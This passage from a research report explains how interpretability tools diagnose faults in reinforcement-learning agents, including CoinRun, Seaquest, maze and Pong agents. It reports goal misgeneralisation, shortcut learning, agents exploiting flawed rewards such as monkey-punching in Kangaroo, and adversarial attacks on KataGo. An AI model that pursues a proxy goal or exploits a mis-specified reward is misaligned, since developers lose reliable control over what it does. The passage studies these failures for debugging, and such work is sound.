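The trained agent failed about 1 level in 200. Hilton and colleagues examined a few of these failures and could usually explain them. In one, an enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far to the right and couldn't avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared. In another, the platform the agent was going to land on moved below the bottom of the screen, and the agent didn't move far enough to reach it. In a third, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy.

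The first two failures happened because the network has no memory, so an object that leaves the image no longer affects its decisions. This is a setup fault in this report's terms, although Hilton and colleagues left out memory deliberately so that they wouldn't have to interpret several frames at once.

Chance often contributed too, because the program draws each action at random according to the policy's probabilities and sometimes draws a bad one. A policy that gives a fatal action a probability of 0.1% at every step will take that action in about 10% of levels lasting 100 steps. A developer can test for this by replaying the level and always taking the most probable action.

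Hilton and colleagues also looked for errors in what the network detected by searching for steps where the outcome was much better or worse than the value estimate had predicted. They found two cases, which they called hallucinations, in which the network responded to an object that wasn't there. In the first, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. In the second, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the agent itself, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature.

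The hallucinations are faults in a learned representation, since the image was correct and the network misread it, but they were too brief to change the agent's behaviour. The agent failed levels largely because of its lack of memory and chance. A careful viewer might have guessed the cause of the hidden-buzzsaw failure from an ordinary video. Attribution was most useful for the hallucinations, which were invisible in the agent's play.

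Attribution was also less reliable on such unusual frames. When the agent was mistaken for a buzzsaw, most features had large positive and negative contributions at once, and part of the total didn't fit any of the named features. Hilton and colleagues suggest this may be because the factorisation gives every frame equal weight, so rare frames hardly influence which patterns it finds. This is a drawback for debugging because the rare frames are often important.

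### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

A plausible explanation of a few failures could still be wrong, so Hilton and colleagues tested whether they had named the features correctly by editing the network. If a feature detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws but leave its other skills intact. They removed the feature's direction with the same kind of projection that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, but built the projection into the next layer's weights. Each version of the agent then played 10,000 levels.

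| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each percentage is the share of levels that the agent failed for that reason. Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common, while the other failures barely changed. This is strong evidence that the feature helps the agent avoid buzzsaws. The edit for left-moving enemies was less precise, because failures from right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can change direction, which may explain some of that increase.

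When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels (last row). Removing the buzzsaw feature therefore had only about 40% of the effect of hiding the buzzsaws themselves. Repeating the edit raised this to around 50% at most before other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis didn't find.

The edits also only made the agent worse. Hilton and colleagues left open whether editing weights could correct a mistake, as a developer would want.

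### Why badly trained agents are harder to read

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features mainly in the layer that detects objects, which CoinRun arranges at random. The layers below and above were much harder to interpret, and the game has only a few visual patterns and simple rules. This led the researchers to propose the **diversity hypothesis**: a network usually forms features that people can understand if, and only if, its training data vary enough in the kind of thing those features describe, such as objects.

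Interpretable features are thought to require varied training levels because a network trained on only a few can memorise them instead of learning a general coin detector. The argument that varied levels are enough is weaker. They push the network towards features that work on every level, and such features are more likely to match objects that people recognise, but the features also have to be useful for the task. Hilton and colleagues expect varied levels to produce interpretable features often, but not always.

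To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers independently judged whether each of eight features per agent consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table gives averages over the two agents, and for the features also over the two researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest judgement |
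|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% to 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% to 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% to 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% to 96% |

The trend is clear, but the judgements are noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers didn't know how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could partly infer it, because an agent that has memorised its levels produces an unusually smooth graph of value over time. They also stopped judging features once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated the trend. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

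If the hypothesis is right, examining an agent's internals works worst on some of the agents that most need debugging. An agent trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of them, a slightly higher rate than the agents trained on 100,000 levels achieved on theirs, so its training reward would not reveal the problem. But its features responded to irrelevant background objects, and its value estimate rose steadily, as if it had memorised how many steps each level takes. A developer investigating why this agent failed on new levels would find few features that could explain it.

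The unreadable features might be a clue that the agent trained on too few levels, but they wouldn't show whether a developer chose 100 levels or a bug kept resetting the random number generator. Counting the distinct levels in the training log or testing the agent on new levels would reveal the shortage much faster than judging features.

### A shortcut planted in the screen

Hilton and colleagues didn't know in advance what was wrong with their agent. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, had earlier tested a simpler method on agents with a known flaw. They blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the policy changed:

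S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original screen, I′ is the blurred one, and π gives the scores the network assigns to the actions before converting them to probabilities. If blurring the ball in Pong changes the scores for two actions from (2.0, 0.5) to (1.0, 0.9), the differences are 1.0 and −0.4, and S is ½ × (1.00 + 0.16) = 0.58. Repeating this across the screen gives a heat map, called a saliency map, of the regions that matter to the decision. Blurring has an advantage over covering a region with a grey square, because the square adds edges and colour that the network might respond to.

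Greydanus and colleagues created the flaw by adding a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. For one set of agents, these pixels encoded the action that an expert agent was most likely to take. A control set received random hint pixels. Both sets learned to imitate the expert, and training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above the human baseline. Greydanus and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two kinds of agent by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly differed in all three games tested. Agents with useful hints attended to the hint pixels, while the control agents attended to the game.

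They also asked 31 students to compare two Breakout agents, first in ordinary video and then in the same video with saliency maps. The share who correctly judged the control agent to be more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. With the maps, 67.7% identified the hint pixels as the first agent's main source of information. Everyone saw the plain video first, so a second look may account for a little of the improvement, but it couldn't have shown them the role of the hint pixels as directly as the maps did.

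The experiment is good evidence that saliency maps can reveal a shortcut that isn't apparent from an agent's behaviour. It was an easy case, though, because the shortcut occupied a fixed spot on the screen where nothing else happened. The agents also learned by imitation, so none of the usual problems of reinforcement learning could interfere. And a developer who suspected the hint pixels could test them without a map, by scrambling them and checking whether the score dropped.

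Greydanus and colleagues then applied the method to agents that played badly for unknown reasons. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to follow the corridors, whose appearance changes as the player eats the dots, and ignored the ghosts and their own character. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they noticed that being caught by a ghost earned zero instead of a penalty. In Frostbite, the agent attended to the goal at the top of the screen instead of the platform it had to jump to next. In Enduro, a racing game, it focused on distant mountains instead of the car ahead.

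The Ms. Pac-Man case shows how a symptom inside the network can lead a developer to a possible setup fault. The diagnosis remains a guess because Greydanus and colleagues didn't add a penalty and train the agent again. Even without a penalty, an agent caught by a ghost loses the points it would have earned later, so it already had some reason to avoid ghosts. Too little training could have produced the same saliency map.

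Their explanation of a successful Pong agent needs similar caution. The agent's saliency map showed hardly any response to the ball while the agent positioned its paddle for a winning shot, so they concluded that it had memorised a sequence of moves that always beats the predictable opponent. Atrey and colleagues later criticised this use of saliency maps, arguing that a map can suggest such an explanation but can't establish it. Varying the opponent's movements would have tested the explanation directly.

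### Generating the screens an agent misjudges

A saliency map explains an agent's behaviour on a given screen, so the developer must already have found a screen where something goes wrong. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generated such screens from the agent's value estimates. The obvious method, adjusting the pixels of random noise until the agent gives it a very low value, for example, produced images that looked nothing like the game. Hilton and colleagues got only featureless clouds of colour when they used this method in CoinRun.

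Rupprecht and colleagues therefore trained a second network on 10,000 frames of the agent's play to compress each screen into a short code and redraw it. They then searched for codes whose redrawn screens gave the agent's values a chosen property. To find screens where even the best action looks bad, they minimised a smooth version of the maximum value:

T⁻(q) = Σ qᵢe^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the agent's value for action i. A larger β brings T⁻ closer to the true maximum. For example, if the action values are 1 and 3 and β is 1, T⁻ is 2.76. Other targets find screens where the agent rates one action very high and another very low, or where it rates a chosen action as high as possible.

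The redrawing network has to preserve whatever the agent relies on, so its training gave extra weight to the parts of the screen that affected the policy. Rupprecht and colleagues tested the network by having agents play from redrawn screens. In Pong, the agent scored 14 with both real and redrawn screens, but −8 with screens from an ordinary redrawing network, which tends to leave out the ball. In Q*bert, the score fell from 64 with real screens to 31 with redrawn ones, so some generated screens may mislead because they are badly drawn.

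One of their findings was close to the Seaquest failure used as an example throughout this report. For each action, they searched for Seaquest screens where the agent gave that action a high value. Many of the screens had a nearly empty oxygen gauge. This makes sense for "up", the only action that could save the submarine, but it happened for every other action too. Rupprecht and colleagues inferred that the agent hadn't learned to surface when oxygen was low. They then watched it play and found that it mostly died from suffocation rather than from hitting enemies.

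The second step confirmed the weakness, but it also showed that simply counting the causes of death would have been enough to find it. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found the flaw in the 10,000 training frames, but argue that reviewing a handful of generated screens is much quicker.

The generated screens also don't show why the agent never learned to surface. It trained for only 2 million steps, and its discount factor was 0.95, so a reward 100 steps away counted for 0.6% of an immediate one, compared with 37% at a discount factor of 0.99. The short training or the low discount factor could have kept the agent from learning to give up points now to breathe later. A network that couldn't read the gauge might also have produced similar screens. Changing only the gauge on a fixed screen and checking whether the values changed would have helped to tell these explanations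 apart.

Rupprecht and colleagues used the method to predict a failure in a driving simulator. They trained an agent in a city where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe, then generated situations that the agent gave a low value. These contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person, so the researchers suspected that the agent hadn't learned that pedestrians matter. When they moved the agent to a city where people stepped into the road while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

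The prediction was correct, but the missing pedestrians were ambiguous evidence because the redrawing network had learned from the same safe city and may have been unable to draw a person in front of the car. In either case, the fault lay in the training environment, and the agent's code and learning algorithm could have been working correctly.

### Larger agents and newer tools

Later studies used more precise tools on a wider range of agents. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million weights, trained first on videos of people playing and then with reinforcement learning. The agent normally starts by chopping down a tree. When the researchers held a villager in brown clothes in place under some leaves, the agent punched the villager to death in about 30% of episodes, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk.

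Jucys and colleagues found this by setting up a scene meant to fool the agent, not by reading the network. They knew that image networks often rely on superficial cues and guessed that brown under green might be one. The internal evidence was only suggestive. A picture built from one layer's activations showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. They also switched off each of 8,192 attention outputs (signals that carry information between frames) one at a time. This changed the agent's actions only when it was already uncertain, and not while it was attacking with near-total confidence.

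Jucys and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by blocking any attack to which the agent gave a probability below 99%. The agent stopped attacking the villager and still made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass. The threshold blocked the mistake without correcting what the network had learned. They compare their work to a biology lab with a single rat, because they studied one saved copy of one agent, and retraining with a different seed might produce different mistakes.

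*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. The opponent leads KataGo into forming a large circular group of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until just one move before. The researchers compared KataGo's activations on these circular positions with its activations on minimally changed positions that it judged correctly, where the circle was broken. A few channels in layer 26 differed clearly, while earlier layers showed no comparable trend.

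Training KataGo against the attack changed its activations in a similar pattern, so those channels are a promising place to look for the fault. The researchers treated them as a lead, since a difference in activations doesn't prove that the channels cause the misjudgement.

Researchers have also studied agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to read an agent's planned moves from its activations, and changed its behaviour by adding the probes' directions to those activations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced how a Sokoban network builds such plans. Some channels mark planned moves, and certain weights extend a path from one square to the next. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 let the agent hold longer paths in its activations. This change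 strengthened an ability, unlike the buzzsaw edit, but longer plans are useful only if they are correct.

An odd preference inside a network isn't always a mistake. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examined an agent trained on Heist, a maze game where the player must collect blue, green and red keys in that order before reaching a gem. When the agent could choose between targets, it went for blue first about 93% of the time, and its activations had a strong built-in bias towards that order. This was the right order during training, so the preference would be a fault only in levels with different rules.

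Newer work has also tried to make feature names less subjective. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on an agent that plays a rule-learning game, and scored its features against a predefined list of concepts, such as which shape the agent selected. This reduces the disagreement seen in the CoinRun judgements, but it could still miss features outside that list.

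The diversity hypothesis has had less influence on how researchers choose their agents. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared heat maps from five kinds of agent on CoinRun, using only 10 levels. If the hypothesis holds, those agents were unlikely to develop general object detectors, and differences between their maps may partly reflect what each agent memorised.

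### Flawed agents beside sound ones

The CoinRun, Seaquest and Minecraft studies each examined an agent without comparing it with a sound one, so they can't show how often the same signs appear in sound agents. Olson and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, training one normal Space Invaders agent and one whose input hid its own ship. Most other ways of blinding an agent affected its play too obviously. With half the screen hidden, the agent played only in the visible half, and with the bullets hidden, it spent most of the game under the barriers. The agent that couldn't see its ship needed 160 million training steps but reached almost the same score as the normal one.

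Olson and colleagues explained each agent's decisions with counterfactual images, which show how the screen would have to change for the agent to choose a different action. They asked 30 people without machine-learning expertise to find the flawed agent, first from videos and then from these images. The share who chose correctly rose from 57% to 90%. Nobody recognized from the videos that the ship was hidden from the flawed agent, but 60% did with the images. The main clue was that the ship never moved in the flawed agent's images, because moving something the agent can't see won't change its action. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) repeated the comparison with another way of generating the images, and the hidden ship again never moved.

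A second group of 30 received real game frames that the network represented similarly but that led to a different action. Their success fell from 63% to 47%, a drop that could be chance, and only 17% named the flaw. These frames often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, and in some the ship had moved, even for the agent that couldn't see it. So the first group benefited from the particular explanation, not just from a second look at the agents.

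The task was much easier than ordinary debugging because participants knew that one of two agents had a faulty sensor, and they chose the missing object from a list of four. A developer could have found the same fault by displaying the network's input, as OpenAI did when the fish disappeared from Seaquest.

In *Bench the Weights* (2026), an AI agent planted faults in trained networks by altering up to 3% of a network's weights, and another agent had to find and reverse the changes. The networks weren't specifically reinforcement learning agents. Each fault also had an exact repair because the network had worked before it was altered, whereas an agent trained by a faulty program has no working version to restore.

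None of these studies trained otherwise identical agents with a code error, a setup fault or neither, and then tested whether examining their internals could distinguish the three. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that would come closer. An AI coding agent would try to repair deliberately broken RL agents with and without explanation methods. The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. Rachum and colleagues published the design in August 2026, before running the pilot.

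## When an agent pursues the wrong goal, can its internals show why?

A Seaquest agent that suffocates is clearly playing badly, but an agent can also play skilfully and pursue the wrong goal, even when its code is correct. In **goal misgeneralisation**, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one the developer meant its reward to teach. This typically happens when two goals earn nearly the same reward during training, so the reward does little to favour the intended one.

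### The moved coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in CoinRun. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The coin, worth 10 points, was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained with different seeds did the same.

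Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels and scored it differently. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. Many coins lie along the route, however, and a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, collected 55.50%. With so many levels, the gap is too large to be chance, but the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain it. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

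The agent's behaviour alone rules out many code errors. An agent trained on scrambled observations, or on rewards paired with the wrong screens, would be very unlikely to finish levels it had never seen. When Langosco and colleagues retrained the agent with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of the levels, the failure became much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The same code can therefore train an agent to pursue the intended goal, so the coin must be visible in the network's input and its reward must reach the learner.

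The level generator could still contain a mistake. If a developer meant to scatter the coins but a bug put them all at the end, the trained agent would be the same as if the placement were deliberate. A developer who looked at a few dozen training levels would see that the coin is always in the same place, and would know whether that was intended.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for distinguishing a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares the probability of the agent's route, τ, under two explanations. The first assumes the agent is pursuing some goal R and averages the route's probability over all possible goals, p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), where η(R) is the prior probability of each goal. The second assumes the agent has no goal and averages over simple policies in the same way. If the reward is low but the route is more probable under the first explanation, the agent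 is pursuing the wrong goal.

They tried this on a 20 × 20 grid. For routes to the place where the goal used to be, the negative log probabilities were 14.1 with a goal and 30 without, so the goal explanation was about 8 million times as probable. For an agent that wandered at random, they were 72 with a goal and 69 without, which slightly favours having no goal. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the team relied on watching the agents.

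### Does the agent detect the coin?

As with Seaquest's oxygen gauge, the agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it fails to detect the coin or detects it and runs past.

Langosco and colleagues first compared the value function's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference, while being near the end of the level raised the estimate a lot. So the value estimate doesn't depend on the coin, but other parts of the network might still detect it.

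They then made the end wall passable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, so an agent guided by that estimate would have stayed there. Instead, it continued right through the wall in all 114 cases. Although the policy and the value function share most of their layers, the policy had learned moving right as a substitute for the coin, while the value function had learned reaching the wall. Explaining the value estimate therefore doesn't necessarily explain the agent's actions.

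The evidence on whether CoinRun agents detect the coin is mixed. Hilton and colleagues found a coin feature in their agent, and when Langosco's team tested that agent on levels with moved coins, it also ran past them. This suggests an agent can detect the coin and ignore it. But when the team repeated the feature analysis on levels with moved coins, no feature cleanly picked out coins. Coins appeared in several features, some of which also contained buzzsaws or coloured ground. The network may recognise a coin partly by its usual surroundings.

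Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, came to a different conclusion. They let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help, and found that agents using methods based on their internal state asked only after making a mistake. Further analysis suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. But these were different agents, and separate training runs may differ in whether the network learns to detect the coin. Probing one agent for the coin's position and then editing its activations could settle whether that agent represents the coin.

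### A mouse with two goals

Researchers have made such an edit in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse often still went to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

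They began with behaviour, using about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner forked. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple formula based on three distances, including that between the cheese and the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that looked close on the screen, even if walls made the path long.

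Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. By eye, they found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with those from a different maze and checked the mouse's most probable action at the fork. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% measures the replacement's other effects, so the cheese's position accounts for most of the 40%.

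They could also redirect the mouse by changing a single activation. When they set one point in channel 55 to +5.5, the mouse often headed for the matching place in the maze. They measured this with a path score, the geometric mean of the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of the n actions that lead straight to the target:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the score averaged 0.647 over all target squares. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. These scores aren't success rates, because a mouse with a score of 0.647 on a ten-step path has a 1.3% chance of taking those ten steps in a row (0.647¹⁰), although it may still arrive after pausing or turning back. The unedited mouse already tends to go to some of these squares, so the edit accounts for only part of the score.

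The edits worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Actually putting cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

In this network, the mouse detects the cheese and often acts on it, but the corner attracts it too. A developer would want to strengthen the first tendency or weaken the second, and Mini and colleagues tried both by editing the network's activations. To get a "cheese vector", they subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there when added, but no less likely when subtracted. These edits could therefore make the fault worse but not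 repair it. Changing the training levels worked better. Langosco and colleagues found that the mouse went to the cheese more reliably as they enlarged the region where it could appear, though the region had to be quite large before the mouse stopped relying on location.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report further clues from the maze networks. In one maze with no cheese, the mouse had a more than 80% chance of moving up, towards the corner. In another, it started in the top-right corner with the cheese at the bottom left, and had a less than 10% chance of moving left, towards the cheese. This counts against one of their hypotheses, that the mouse treats the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese. In a third maze, the saliency map was strong around the cheese even though the mouse moved away from it.

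Trim and Grayston also found no channel that responded specifically to the cheese in the second block of layers, where Mini and colleagues found 11. They suggested that the network might ignore the cheese at that stage, or that the image there was too coarse to show it. They seem to have looked slightly earlier in the block, and they judged by eye from single mazes, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. Still, it shows how easily a developer could look in the wrong layer and conclude that a network can't detect something.

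Chance can also affect which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, as if it had learned to look for the colour and not the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that some agents seemed to prefer the shape. The agents' choices correlated with their preference between a green line and a red one, which suggests that each network had learned, arbitrarily, to detect the goal through one of the image's colour channels. If so, it would be wrong to explain an agent's choice of the red line as a preference for lines, even though that explanation fits its behaviour in the original test.

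### Watching the wrong paddle

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an agent can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

They found this with an agent designed to be readable. One program lists the objects on the screen and their positions, and another calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The researchers found a correlation of 0.996 between the height of the opponent's paddle and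 the height of the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

To find out whether ordinary deep networks had learned the same shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the readable agents and the ordinary ones dropped to about the level of random play. Importance maps, which are similar to saliency maps, had not revealed the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent playing properly.

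Hiding the opponent's paddle also makes the screen unfamiliar, which could confuse even an agent that didn't rely on the paddle. The researchers made another version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Performance fell too, which is better evidence for the shortcut. They also removed the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects and retrained the agent. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could now play against the invisible opponent. An ordinary deep network has no such list, so a developer would have to change its training instead, for example by making the opponent less predictable.

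Delfosse and colleagues describe the problem as previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested it without examining a network's internals. It compared agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball with agents trained against one that moved randomly half the time. The first group learned to win more often but seemed likely to generalise poorly, and the paper suggested that they were using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. The decision tree made the shortcut much more explicit, but a developer could have guessed it by thinking about the opponent's program.

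In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to other Atari games. They changed the games in ways that should make them easier or leave them about as hard, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken must cross a road. They compared agents with people who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes. People did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, and the others generally did worse.

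These figures overstate how fragile agents are in general, because Blüml and colleagues chose games and changes that most agents handled badly but that the researchers expected people to cope with. Across a broader set of changes, IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert human players. The drops also don't show that an agent had the wrong goal. If the chicken fails to cross the road when the cars are stationary, the agent may be relying on a shortcut, or the stationary cars may produce activations that its policy can't handle. Langosco and colleagues would call the second a capability failure. Blüml and colleagues argue that only changing the game can reliably expose a shortcut, since importance maps don't show how the agent uses what they highlight.

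### Is the reward itself wrong?

A developer should check whether the reward encourages the unwanted behaviour before looking for a wrong goal in the network. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to the top floor to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents scored well without completing the level. When they added a reward for moving towards the baby, their interpretable agent completed it. A high score with the wrong behaviour suggests a faulty reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal earns little reward once the situation changes.

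It is harder to check why an agent failed when its reward comes from a network trained on people's choices or examples. The learned reward may be wrong, or training may have failed to find a good policy for it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, proposed inspecting the reward network directly, ideally before training any policy on it.

Michaud and colleagues started with a small grid where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The goal was in the top-left or bottom-right corner. They trained a network to predict the reward from the screens before and after each move, using the correct reward as the label. A saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second screen. This was odd because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so only the first screen shows where the goal was. They guessed that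 the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is.

They tested the rule suggested by the saliency map on screens they had edited by hand, and the results confirmed it. When they removed the goal, the network predicted about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two goals, it predicted about 0 when the agent reached one of them. With many goals, the prediction was strongly negative.

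In a version of the grid that always had two goals, agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even though the learned rule was wrong. The network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The rule would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would learn to seek it out.

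More generally, two reward functions can give very different numbers and still have the same best policy. For example, a developer can choose any function Φ of the situation and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long episode, with later rewards discounted by γ, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. The agent's actions don't affect this amount, so the best policy stays the same. A saliency map would still reflect the added terms, because it measures every change in the reward network's output, including those that don't affect the best policy.

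The Atari experiments had the same problem. In Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display, because it changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to help, and the network used the ball instead. Removing the display made the learned Seaquest reward much noisier. Michaud and colleagues then trained agents on the true and learned rewards, with and without the display.

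| Game | Score display | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | removed | 934 | 540 |

Comparing the last two columns can separate a wrong reward from a wrong policy. With the display shown in Seaquest, the same learning algorithm earned 1746 from the true reward and 712 from the learned one, so the learned reward was probably holding the agent back. The true-reward column also acts as a control. Removing the display lowered the agent's return by 24% with the learned reward and by 47% with the true reward. A noisy reward network can't explain the second drop, so the first doesn't confirm that the noisy reward did harm. Some of these differences may be chance variation between runs.

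Outside research, developers rarely have the true reward, so they learn one. They can still measure how well the policy scores under the learned reward. If it scores highly but does the wrong thing, the learned reward may be wrong, whereas a low score means that training the policy has failed, whether or not the reward is right. Developers can also construct a few situations by hand, with an obvious correct ranking, and check whether the reward network ranks them correctly. Later work such as *SAFER* (2025) has used sparse autoencoders to inspect the reward models that guide language-model training.

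### Predicting a wrong goal in advance

In all these cases, researchers knew or suspected what the agent was doing wrong before they confirmed the cause. Inspection would be more useful if it could reveal a wrong goal while the agent still behaves well. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, posed this as an open problem in *200 COP in MI*, part of a series that began in December 2022. He asked whether someone could build on the CoinRun feature analysis to predict that the agent would ignore a moved coin. He suggested two tiny networks that misgeneralise in grid worlds as easier starting points.

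No published solution to the CoinRun problem had been found by December 2026, but several studies address related questions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict how agents will behave in unfamiliar environments, using over 100 training pipelines and more than 250 test environments, but it bases its predictions on how the agent was trained rather than on the network's internals. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses internal states and compares this approach with running a simulation, but it predicts actions and events during deployment, such as whether the agent will turn left in five seconds. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes language models for representations of their surroundings and plans as they navigate.

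Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, ACE, to make the possible goals explicit. ACE collected images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any rewards there, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After more training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. ACE needed images from the changed levels, so it didn't predict the failure from the original training alone.

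The coin feature in Hilton and colleagues' agent shows why it is hard to predict an agent's behavior from its features. A developer who saw that this feature raised the value estimate could reasonably have predicted that the agent would go for a moved coin, but would have been wrong. The coin and the end wall always appear together in training, so finding features for both gives little indication of which one the policy needs.

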